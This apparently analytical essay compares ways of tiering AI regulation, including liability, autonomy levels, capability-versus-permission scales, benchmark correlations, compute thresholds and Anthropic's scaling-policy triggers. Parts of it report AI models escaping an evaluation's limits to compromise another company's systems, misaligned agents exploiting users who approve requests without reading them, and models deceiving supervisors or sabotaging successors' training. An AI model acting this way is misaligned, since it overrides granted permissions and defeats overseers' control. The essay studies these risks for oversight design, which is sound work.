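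Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI, mainly to prevent superintelligence. He calls computation a blunt tool for dealing with AGI because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. For AGI he relies on liability at first and regulation later. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm whether or not they were careless, and in some cases their leaders would face personal criminal liability. Systems that lack one of the properties would have a "safe harbour" under the ordinary rule that a developer is liable only if it was at fault.

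| Properties | Aguirre's example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, general and highly intelligent | Full AGI | Strict liability, in some cases personal and criminal |
| Autonomous and general, but weak | A trustworthy personal assistant with limited abilities | Lower, fault-based liability |
| Autonomous and capable, but narrow | A self-driving car | Existing regulation, with no enhanced liability |
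| General and highly capable, but passive | A system largely unable to act independently | Lower, fault-based liability |
| Only one of the three | None given | A safe harbour that is even easier to claim |

His model is the law on transporting hazardous materials, which imposes strict liability on those who move explosives or poisons. He prefers to begin with liability because it is quicker than regulation, and notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect. Judges could also halt clearly dangerous projects. Once regulation was in place, complying with it would become the safe harbour. The most dangerous systems would then need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development or deployment, while weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter rules.

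Liability avoids one weakness of tiers based on test scores, because no official has to grade a system before its release. Instead, the developer judges the risk and pays if it judges badly. Aguirre admits that precise boundaries are difficult to draw here and that no definition of AGI will satisfy everyone. A court would still have to decide what counts as "high" autonomy, perhaps after a disaster.

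The combination also leaves out some of the worst misuse. The chatbot that coaches a novice through making a weapon is passive, so it would qualify for a safe harbour. A narrow tool that designs pathogens only when asked lacks two of the properties and would qualify even more easily. Their developers would still be liable for negligence, and other laws might apply, but the heaviest duties would not. Aguirre counts the spread of destructive technology among the dangers of AGI, but his condition is better suited to AI that replaces people or escapes their control than to AI that helps someone do harm.

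A passive model can also become part of an autonomous system. A customer can write a program that calls the model repeatedly and passes its answers to other software, and the resulting system may act for hours without human involvement. Whether the system is autonomous then depends on how the customer set it up.

### Certificates for an agent's behaviour

Feng and colleagues base their scale on that setup. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. To show that a developer can choose the user's role, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, and give it the same request at every level, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

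| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the planning | Full control of the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Can edit anything and take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks about sources and direction | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
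| L4 | Approver | Works alone, except to ask for logins or for sign-off on decisions such as the report's format | Can approve or reject |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Under one proposal, an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. Because a certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, changing any of these could invalidate it, and the developer would then have to apply for renewal.

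Duties could then vary by level. Agents certified at L4 or L5 might need more rigorous testing of their long-term planning, while tests of L2 and L3 agents might focus on when and how they ask the user for help. Certification improves on grading models alone because a certificate covers a deployment, but it could be a lot of work. A company that changes its agent's prompts every week would need a very quick renewal process.

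Feng and colleagues also criticise safety policies that set thresholds by whether a model can complete a task autonomously. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself, while an L4 agent fails the same test because it needs a user's approval. Such a threshold would rate the L4 agent as safer, even though the two are about equally risky if the user only has to click "approve". The example also counts against using autonomy levels to measure danger, since it shows that agents at different levels can be about equally risky.

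One proposed way to measure autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". An agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a user helps by giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This method doesn't distinguish between the different reasons an agent can need help. A careful agent may fail alone because its developer made it stop and wait for approval. A reckless one may fail alone because it rushes ahead and deletes the wrong files, but do well once a user corrects it. Both could be rated L4 or L3, although nothing makes the reckless agent stop and ask. That may not matter much for describing how useful an agent is without help, but certifying that an agent will go no higher than L3 requires evidence that it does stop.

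### One high score or all of them

Liu and colleagues, from the Responsible AI Institute, turn these user roles into risk tiers for agents that organisations build for themselves. L1 and L2 indicate low risk, L3 and L4 medium, and L5 high. They also score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation.

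Liu and colleagues put an agent in the top tier if it has a single score of 3, whereas the rules of Reynolds and Aguirre apply the heaviest duties only to systems that are high on everything. Liu and colleagues don't want an average to hide one serious problem. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 averages about 1.17, which would look like low risk. But the rule produces more false alarms. Long-term memory scores 3, for instance, so a note-taking assistant that remembers its user's preferences gets the same tier as an agent that can carry out irreversible transactions.

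Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use a similar rule to decide who may access an AI system. Their tiers run from AI for learning, open to almost anyone, through AI for research and development, to frontier AI, open only to vetted organisations and subject to identity checks and logging. They rate a system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of its domain, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest rating determines its tier. An agent authorised to act in the outside world for long periods moves towards the frontier tier even if its capability alone would put it lower.

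Toh and Jain say that tests for dangerous capabilities should largely decide the boundary of the frontier tier, so one alarming result could be enough to place an uneven model there, whatever its general score. The tier is then a common label for several separate triggers. This keeps some of the benefit of a shared vocabulary, since a lawmaker can refer to "frontier tier" in a statute. But a developer couldn't tell from the label alone whether to filter weapons advice or limit an agent's spending, so someone would still have to report which trigger applied.

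### Separating ability from permission

Zheng and colleagues grade capability autonomy (C1 to C5) and permitted autonomy (A1 to A5) on separate scales. They compare this to ordinary employment, where ability and authority are also separate.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the system may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it |
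| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other mitigations |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make decisions within policies that people set in advance |

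Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits its autonomy level, so a C4 system may go no higher than A4. They then consider the possible impact, whether people could reverse the system's actions, who would be accountable and what mitigations exist, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower autonomy level. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every action and corrects any mistake directly, the company should redesign the system instead of deploying it.

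ExxonMobil, for example, has a system that finds and repairs gaps in a large data platform, which includes live readings from drilling sensors. A user can tell it to "find and fix data gaps", and a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents that locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair. Each specialised agent is C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents turn a goal into a series of steps. The company runs it at A3, with a person monitoring the results and approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the platform.

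A second system, which helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, is C3 but only gives advice (A2). Engineers can't easily check its conclusions against an independent source, and nobody can undo installing the wrong equipment down a well. For both systems, the reasons for caution came from the setting.

Zheng and colleagues clearly reject the fixed table, in which each capability level has its own safeguards. They say that the data system could also run at A2, and that the company could move it up or down without reassessing its capability. Capability only limits the highest autonomy level allowed. Even that limit is debatable, because they write that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a tight scope, while their own table limits a C1 system to A1.

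There is little evidence that the split works in practice. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate its effectiveness, but they report no error rates and don't compare it with another method. The examples do show that reviewers in a large company can assign the two levels separately and explain why they differ.

### When a system can go beyond its permission

Separating ability from permission is only as good as the controls that enforce the permission, so an A3 rating means little if the system could act at A4 whenever its instructions failed. In *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) address this by distinguishing nominal from effective autonomy. Nominal autonomy covers the actions the intended workflow permits. Effective autonomy covers whatever the deployed system could plausibly reach through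 its tools, credentials and network connections if a control failed in a foreseeable way or an attacker compromised it. They say the basic risk rating should reflect effective autonomy.

In the ExxonMobil data system, effective autonomy would depend on how the approval step works. If the agent holds credentials that can start a repair job and its instructions tell it to ask first, it stays at A3 only as long as it follows those instructions. If separate software starts the job only after a person approves, the agent stays at A3 even when it misbehaves. Zheng and colleagues mention some controls that don't rely on the agent's judgement, including passing the user's identity to each tool and limiting in code how many times the agent can repeat a process.

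The distinction can change a system's risk category. Burugupalli and colleagues put agents on a ten-step ladder, from retrieving information at step 1 to changing their own decision logic at step 10. They multiply the step by three factors, for how hard the action is to reverse, how hard the system's behaviour is to understand, and how much patients could suffer. A result from 5 up to 10 is moderate risk, and from 10 up to 20 is high. For example, an agent that only recommends changes to a clinical trial is at step 5. If each factor is a middling 1.25, its score is 5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 9.8, which is moderate. If its credentials would also let it send instructions to clinics, its effective autonomy is step 7 and its score is about 13.7, which is high, even though its official job hasn't changed.

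The exact scores are not very reliable. Burugupalli and colleagues chose the factors for illustration, and when they tried a narrower set of factors, three of their four example systems fell one category. They haven't yet tested whether independent assessors would give the same system the same rating, though they plan to.

The risk category also doesn't depend on the score alone. An agent that only retrieves information for direct patient care might score as little as 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which is low risk. But a separate rule puts any agent involved in direct patient care in the "very high" category or above, whatever its score. So even a formula designed to measure risk needed a separate trigger for the harm its designers most wanted to prevent.

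Effective autonomy makes capability relevant again to decisions about permission. Two agents with the same tools and instructions may differ greatly in their ability to get around restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had gone beyond the limits of an internal evaluation and compromised another company's systems. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that isolated test environments and instructions to the model can fail as controls, and that their effectiveness needs proof. A C4 system at A3 therefore needs an extra check of what it could do at A4 with the access it already has. That check depends most on specific abilities, such as hacking and deceiving supervisors, so a general capability level would be a poor substitute for testing them.

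Human supervision can fail in less dramatic ways. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may not notice that the agent left out important data several steps earlier. They count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of users who approve requests without reading them, and ask how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting this to gain more freedom. If users approve requests this way, an agent certified at L4 operates, in practice, close to L5.

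An autonomy certificate would therefore need stronger evidence than a demonstration of the agent's normal behaviour. The outside body would have to test the agent with its approval step bypassed, or with a user who approves every request, and see how much it can do.

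## How well general capability predicts particular dangers

A model's general capability level would be a good substitute for testing hacking or deception directly if those abilities rose in step with its other abilities. The fixed table and Reynolds's tiers both depend on this assumption. Researchers have collected many test scores that can be used to check it for real models.

### How much one factor explains

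Researchers usually study this with principal component analysis. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test), and rescale the columns so that every benchmark counts equally. The method then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this sum captures most of the variation and all its weights are positive. Researchers often call such a sum a general factor, and they can use a model's value on it as a general capability score.

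*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 12 benchmarks on subjects from school maths to medicine. The general factor captured 78.3% of the variation among 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 70.8% among 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general factor. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of maths. The general factor captured 90% of the variation among those 19. He compares this with a typical 40% to 60% for tests of human abilities, and 66% in a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac.

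Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a lower figure from newer and harder tests. For *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and the general factor captured about half the variation. Many scores were missing, so Epoch estimated them from similar models, which may make the pattern look stronger than it is.

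These percentages are easier to interpret as correlations. When every benchmark counts equally, the share of variation the general factor captures is its average squared correlation with the individual benchmarks. So the square root of that share is a rough guide to how strongly a typical benchmark correlates with the factor.

| Analysis | Models | Variation captured | Typical correlation with the factor |
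|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 90% | 0.95 |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 78.3% | 0.88 |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 70.8% | 0.84 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | 0.81 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | About 50% | 0.71 |

Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's result with that of Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the conflict partly to the tests, since a factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, and the right tests for AI may differ from those for people. The tests can also leave out dangerous abilities. If the grid has no hacking test, hacking skill can't affect the general factor, however large that factor is.

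Epoch also found a weaker second pattern, in which some models were better at operating computers and doing office tasks than expected from their general scores, and worse at advanced maths and interpreting images. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

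Epoch uses this pattern to ask why one factor dominates. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so a developer can only make a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though still not conclusive.

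The difference matters a lot for safeguards. If the relationship is deep, a model's general level is a fairly reliable sign of its hacking skill. If it is contingent, it will last only as long as developers keep investing in the same mix of skills. A company could end it with its next model by concentrating on cybersecurity or by removing weapons knowledge from the training data. Removing that knowledge would barely change the model's overall level, so the company would get no credit for it on a general scale.

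### Dangerous knowledge, and what a model does with it

Tests of dangerous knowledge provide the best evidence for a single scale. Ren and colleagues compared chat models' general capability scores with their results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. They report these as negative numbers because they reverse the scoring, so that a model with less hazardous knowledge scores higher. A benchmark of difficult science questions had a correlation of 0.777 with the same general score, so hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary science knowledge did.

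That is a strong relationship, but the test only measures knowledge, and a model can answer questions about a process without being able to guide a novice past the mistakes. The models also varied widely in size, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training) to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Almost any test would rank those two the same way.

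General capability is a much worse predictor of how a model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. In the same study, the more capable chat models were slightly easier to attack with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The correlations between capability and resistance ranged from -0.28 to -0.43 for three kinds of attack. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to do dangerous things, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

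Even a model's knowledge of the dangerous subject may not predict how well its defences hold or how severe the harm is when they fail. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, ranks 12 models on all three. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.56 with defence and 0.47 with severity, but neither figure is reliable with so few models. The 95% confidence interval for knowledge and severity runs from -0.22 to 0.85, which is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a strong positive one.

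These results concern a model's inclinations and defences, so they are evidence against using general capability to decide how much protection a model needs, but not against using it to predict a dangerous ability. Two models with the same weapons knowledge may need very different amounts of work before release if a simple jailbreak works on only one of them.

### What a high correlation leaves uncertain

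A worked example shows how many mistakes a rule based on general capability would make near its cut-off, even if the correlation between general capability and a particular danger were as high as 0.8 or 0.9.

Suppose that general capability and one dangerous ability follow a bivariate normal distribution across some population of models, so each has a bell-shaped distribution. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages and their correlation is *ρ*, a model with general capability *G* has a predicted dangerous ability of *ρG*. The actual dangerous abilities of models at that level follow a bell curve around the prediction, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *ρ*²).

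A regulator wants safeguards for every model whose dangerous ability exceeds a threshold *T*, but has decided to use the general scale. The natural choice is the rung where predicted danger equals the threshold, which is *G* = *T*/*ρ*. A new model sits half a standard deviation below that rung, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Its predicted danger falls short of the threshold by 0.5*ρ*, and the chance that its actual danger is above the threshold anyway is

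*P* = 1 − Φ(0.5*ρ* / √(1 − *ρ*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the correlation is 0.9, the fraction is 0.45/0.436, or about 1.03, and the chance is about 15%. If the correlation is 0.7, the fraction is 0.35/0.714, or about 0.49, and the chance is about 31%.

| Model's general level | Chance it has the dangerous ability, *ρ* = 0.9 | Chance it has the dangerous ability, *ρ* = 0.7 |
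|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation above the rung | 85% | 69% |
| On the rung | 50% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation below | 15% | 31% |
| One standard deviation below | 2% | 16% |
| Two standard deviations below | Under 0.01% | 2.5% |

Both correlations are realistic. Ren and colleagues' figures for hazardous knowledge are closer to 0.9, while Epoch's analysis of newer benchmarks suggests about 0.7 for a typical test. A progress chart could easily tolerate these errors, but a rule meant to prevent a biological attack probably couldn't leave a model unprotected if it had a 15% chance of needing safeguards, let alone 31%. The rule would also impose safeguards on some models that don't need them, since a model half a standard deviation above the rung has a 15% or 31% chance of not needing them, depending on the correlation.

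The example assumes a normal distribution for simplicity, which real models don't follow exactly. Some skills may appear quite suddenly, and test scores bunch together near 100%. The example also assumes that the regulator knows the correlation, but in practice only a handful of models may have been tested well for a given danger.

### Why the correlation is weaker among frontier models

General capability may predict particular dangers less well among the models that safeguard decisions concern than published correlations between AI benchmarks suggest. Most of those correlations cover models of widely varying capability, while safeguard decisions mostly concern strong models released in the same year. Similarly, height predicts reading ability very well among children aged five to fifteen, because older children are taller and have had more schooling, but it predicts almost nothing within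 a class of ten-year-olds.

Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its analysis of correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though a later paragraph of the analysis swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake. But general capability rises with release date and training compute, so benchmarks that include models from a long period tend to correlate with each other. One of the 17 includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI notes in a summary of the work that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

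The worked example can show how much this matters. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, and that frontier models vary less in general capability but scatter just as widely around the prediction. If their spread in general capability is a fraction *u* of the full spread, the correlation among them is

*ρ*ᵤ = *ρu* / √(*ρ*²*u*² + 1 − *ρ*²).

The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.72 in a group with half the spread, and to 0.46 in a group with a quarter of it. In the group with half the spread, half a standard deviation equals a quarter of a standard deviation on the original scale. A model that far below the rung has a 30% chance of having the dangerous ability, compared with 15% for a model half a standard deviation below it on the original scale.

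Krakauer's figures for separate periods show a decline of this kind. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven released over the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. He sees this as a sign that models are specialising, particularly since reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

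That interpretation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor, and with so few, the general factor would have to capture at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Some of the decline may also come from the tests. He points out that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once the best ones approach full marks, which would lower the correlations even if nobody was specialising. For a regulator it may not matter which explanation is right, because in either case the old benchmarks now reveal little about how the newest models differ.

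### Hacking skill pulled ahead in 2026

Cybersecurity is the clearest recent case of one dangerous ability improving faster than expected. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software, and said it was a leap in the ability to find and exploit flaws in code. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests.

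*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Comparisons of the two models had confused people because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between them.

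The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a similar jump in its own tests, which track the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks almost three times as long and the second almost six times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though it isn't clear whether they mark the start of a new one.

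General capability shows no similar break. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A straight line through two years of results can still hide one model that sits somewhat above it. But if a regulator had written a fixed table in late 2025 that assigned safeguards by general score, it would have relied on how those scores related to hacking skill at the time. The table would have given Mythos Preview safeguards suited to a much weaker hacker, unless its general score had jumped by a similar amount.

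Hacking also involves more than one skill. Epoch separates finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Its index mostly measures exploit writing, and the evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Extra spending could explain much of the rise, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, but earlier AI tools may already have found most of curl's flaws. If a single "cyber" score can hide the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them, a general capability score will hide more such differences.

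Epoch has responded to such differences by publishing separate indexes for particular fields, which let readers see where a model departs from its general level. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155. It does as well at maths as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch explains that its cyber index also includes benchmarks that are not in the general one, so a model could improve greatly on those tests without any change in its general score. The separate indexes don't show which field is advancing fastest, though, because Epoch rescales each one to match the general index.

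### General measures as screens

Every model in these cyber results was already among the strongest available. A fixed table based on general capability might have assigned them the wrong safeguards, but a rule requiring cyber testing for every strong new model would have flagged them. Using a general measure to screen models for testing is a weaker use than assigning safeguards from it directly. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary round of testing, which is much less burdensome than locking down a harmless model, so the people who set a screen can choose a low cut-off.

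In the worked example, a model just under the screening cut-off has no more than a 1% chance of having the dangerous ability only if the cut-off is far enough below the rung. That distance is 1.13 standard deviations if the correlation between general capability and the dangerous ability is 0.9, and 2.37 if it is 0.7. The weaker the correlation, the more harmless models the developer or regulator has to test, and at some point it becomes simpler to test every model.

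#### Gains since the last full test

Anthropic's 2025 screen required comprehensive testing after a fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of improved techniques, since the last comprehensive test. Anthropic said a model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

Comparing each model with the last fully tested one is a good feature because small improvements add up, so two successive versions that each double effective compute reach the fourfold mark together. The tests also concentrated on fields relevant to the company's thresholds, such as coding and science, which made this a narrower measure than a general capability score. Anthropic used calendar time for the other condition because it could not precisely measure gains from better prompting and tools, and it called measuring effective compute an open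 research question.

The screen's weak point is that it was to combine several sets of test data into one weighted figure. Suppose, for simplicity, that the figure averages the number of doublings across ten equally weighted fields. A new model doubles effective compute in nine fields and improves 64-fold, or six doublings, in the tenth. The average is 1.5 doublings, a gain of about 2.8 times, so the model would not need comprehensive testing for up to six months despite the 64-fold gain. Requiring comprehensive testing whenever any field passes the mark would be safer. Even then, the screen would miss a danger that none of the tests covered. The policy had no formal threshold for cyber operations, only a commitment to keep assessing them.

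#### Computing power

The European Union's AI Act uses a simpler measure. As Toh and Jain summarise it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can rebut this presumption. The threshold is more than a screen, because developers of models in the systemic-risk class take on extra duties. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

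Computing power is a practical measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so regulators can act before the model exists. In the older data, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated with hazardous knowledge at 0.911 in biology, 0.830 in chemistry and 0.857 in cybersecurity, about the same as their general capability score. These figures come from the same very mixed group of models, so they support using compute to separate small models from large ones much more than to separate large ones from each other.

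Toh and Jain warn that the relationship between compute and capability changes as training methods become more efficient. Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model this year, and better methods halve the number needed to match it next year. The second model is just as capable, but its 6 × 10²⁴ operations put it below the EU's threshold. They therefore recommend treating a large training run as grounds for moving a model into a stricter tier, but not treating a small one as grounds for keeping it out.

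*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, describes another way the measure can go out of date. Early rules counted the computation used for pre-training, when a language model learns from a large body of data. Since then, reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computation a model uses while answering have both become more important. A rule that counts only pre-training would miss a model whose developer did most of the extra work afterwards. A cut-off on computing power would also miss a small model trained on dangerous biological data, because it needs relatively little computation.

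#### Distance from the best models

Brundage and colleagues set the scope of their proposed audits by results instead of inputs. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. Developers of such systems would face audits, with stricter ones for the companies closest to the front. The definition covers complete systems as well as the models inside them, so better tools around an old model could bring it back into scope.

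A cut-off that moves with the field doesn't go out of date as a fixed number of operations does, but which systems it covers depends on how fast the field is moving. If auditors used Epoch's general index, at the current rate of 14 points a year they would cover every system within about 14 points of the leader. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without reasoning, a system 10 points behind would fall out of scope without becoming any less dangerous. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and want any legal version of the threshold to be easy to revise.

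They also concede that their definition would miss systems that score poorly on general benchmarks but have dangerous abilities in one area, perhaps because of their training data. One solution they suggest is to set several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular risks, and to require an audit of any system that crosses one of them. They would also let technically skilled regulators quickly exempt harmless systems that cross a threshold from the rest of the process.

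Adding thresholds for particular risks would catch more of the narrow systems but lose some of the simplicity that made a general screen attractive. Someone would have to choose the risks, find an inexpensive test for each, and persuade the developers of specialised tools to run it. A biology laboratory that trains a small model to design proteins, for example, may not think of itself as an AI company.

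## Whether a milestone and a trigger can share a definition

A rough general measure may be good enough for screening systems, but a trigger has to determine what the developer must do. The argument for separate definitions is that a milestone, a named point on a descriptive scale, can't do this because it only compares a system with people. On this view, a trigger has to specify who might cause harm, what the harm is, what that actor could do without the system, and how the developer must respond.

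### A percentile and a weapons threshold

Morris and colleagues define Expert AI as performing at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which is a typical milestone. A typical trigger is the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist.

| Question | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Anthropic's non-novel weapons threshold |
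|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm? | Not stated | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| What is the harm? | Not stated | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| What is the comparison? | Adults who have the skill | Not stated |
| How large a difference counts? | Matching or beating 90% of them | "Significantly" helping someone make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon |
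| What must the developer do? | Nothing | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |

The percentile does not settle any safety question, even when the test covers a dangerous subject, because a model can know a lot about virology and still coach a beginner poorly.

Anthropic's threshold is based on the right question, but the word "significantly" is ambiguous. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% triples it but adds only two percentage points. A model that raises it from 20% to 30% adds ten points but multiplies it by only 1.5. "Significantly" could cover either increase, both or neither.

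The missing baseline could matter even more. The 2026 threshold for non-novel weapons omits the 2025 policy's comparison with the online resources of 2023. Suppose a novice would have a 5% chance of success with 2023 resources, 15% with chatbots already on the market, and 18% with a new model. The new model adds 13 percentage points over the 2023 resources but 3 over existing chatbots, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the baseline.

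The trigger is less precise than the milestone, because two testing teams would probably find it easier to agree on a percentile than on whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. Its advantage is that any disagreement between the teams would at least be about how dangerous the model is.

### Triggers that contain milestones

Some of Anthropic's other thresholds make the contrast less clear because they include comparisons with human performance. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers AI that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A descriptive scale could easily include the same comparison.

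Anthropic then specifies an actor, a harm and a baseline, which a descriptive scale would leave out. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The harm is a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat.

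Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had an even plainer milestone among its triggers, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The same wording could appear on a chart of AI progress. The milestone became a trigger because Anthropic attached a security standard to it and a duty to explain how the company had dealt with models that might pursue misaligned goals.

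A threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings is harder to put on a capability chart because it depends on both capability and usage, as Anthropic's column label, "capability or usage threshold", allows. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and that could therefore plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The same model could be above the threshold inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors, and below it as a homework helper.

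### How Anthropic separated its levels from its models

Anthropic first used the same levels for models and safeguards, then separated the two in steps, so its policy is the best available record of what goes wrong with shared levels. In October 2024 the company stopped applying the term "ASL" to models and kept it only for safeguards. It said the change would let it target safeguards at specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

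The 2025 policy shows the benefit of separating capability thresholds from safeguard standards. The threshold for helping novices with weapons required both the ASL-3 deployment standard, which protects against misuse by users, and the ASL-3 security standard, which protects against theft of the model. The entry-level researcher threshold required the security standard and the explanation about misaligned goals, but not the deployment standard. If "ASL-3 model" had remained a category, both thresholds would have required the same safeguards.

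Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published with the change, still followed the old usage, describing ASL-1 as being for models with very basic capabilities.

In October 2024, Anthropic also turned one of its triggers into a checkpoint, which prompts further tests and faster preparation of safeguards but doesn't by itself require stronger protections. The trigger, from its first policy, was a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of an AI system to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better, but had since come to believe that the abilities it first considered did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

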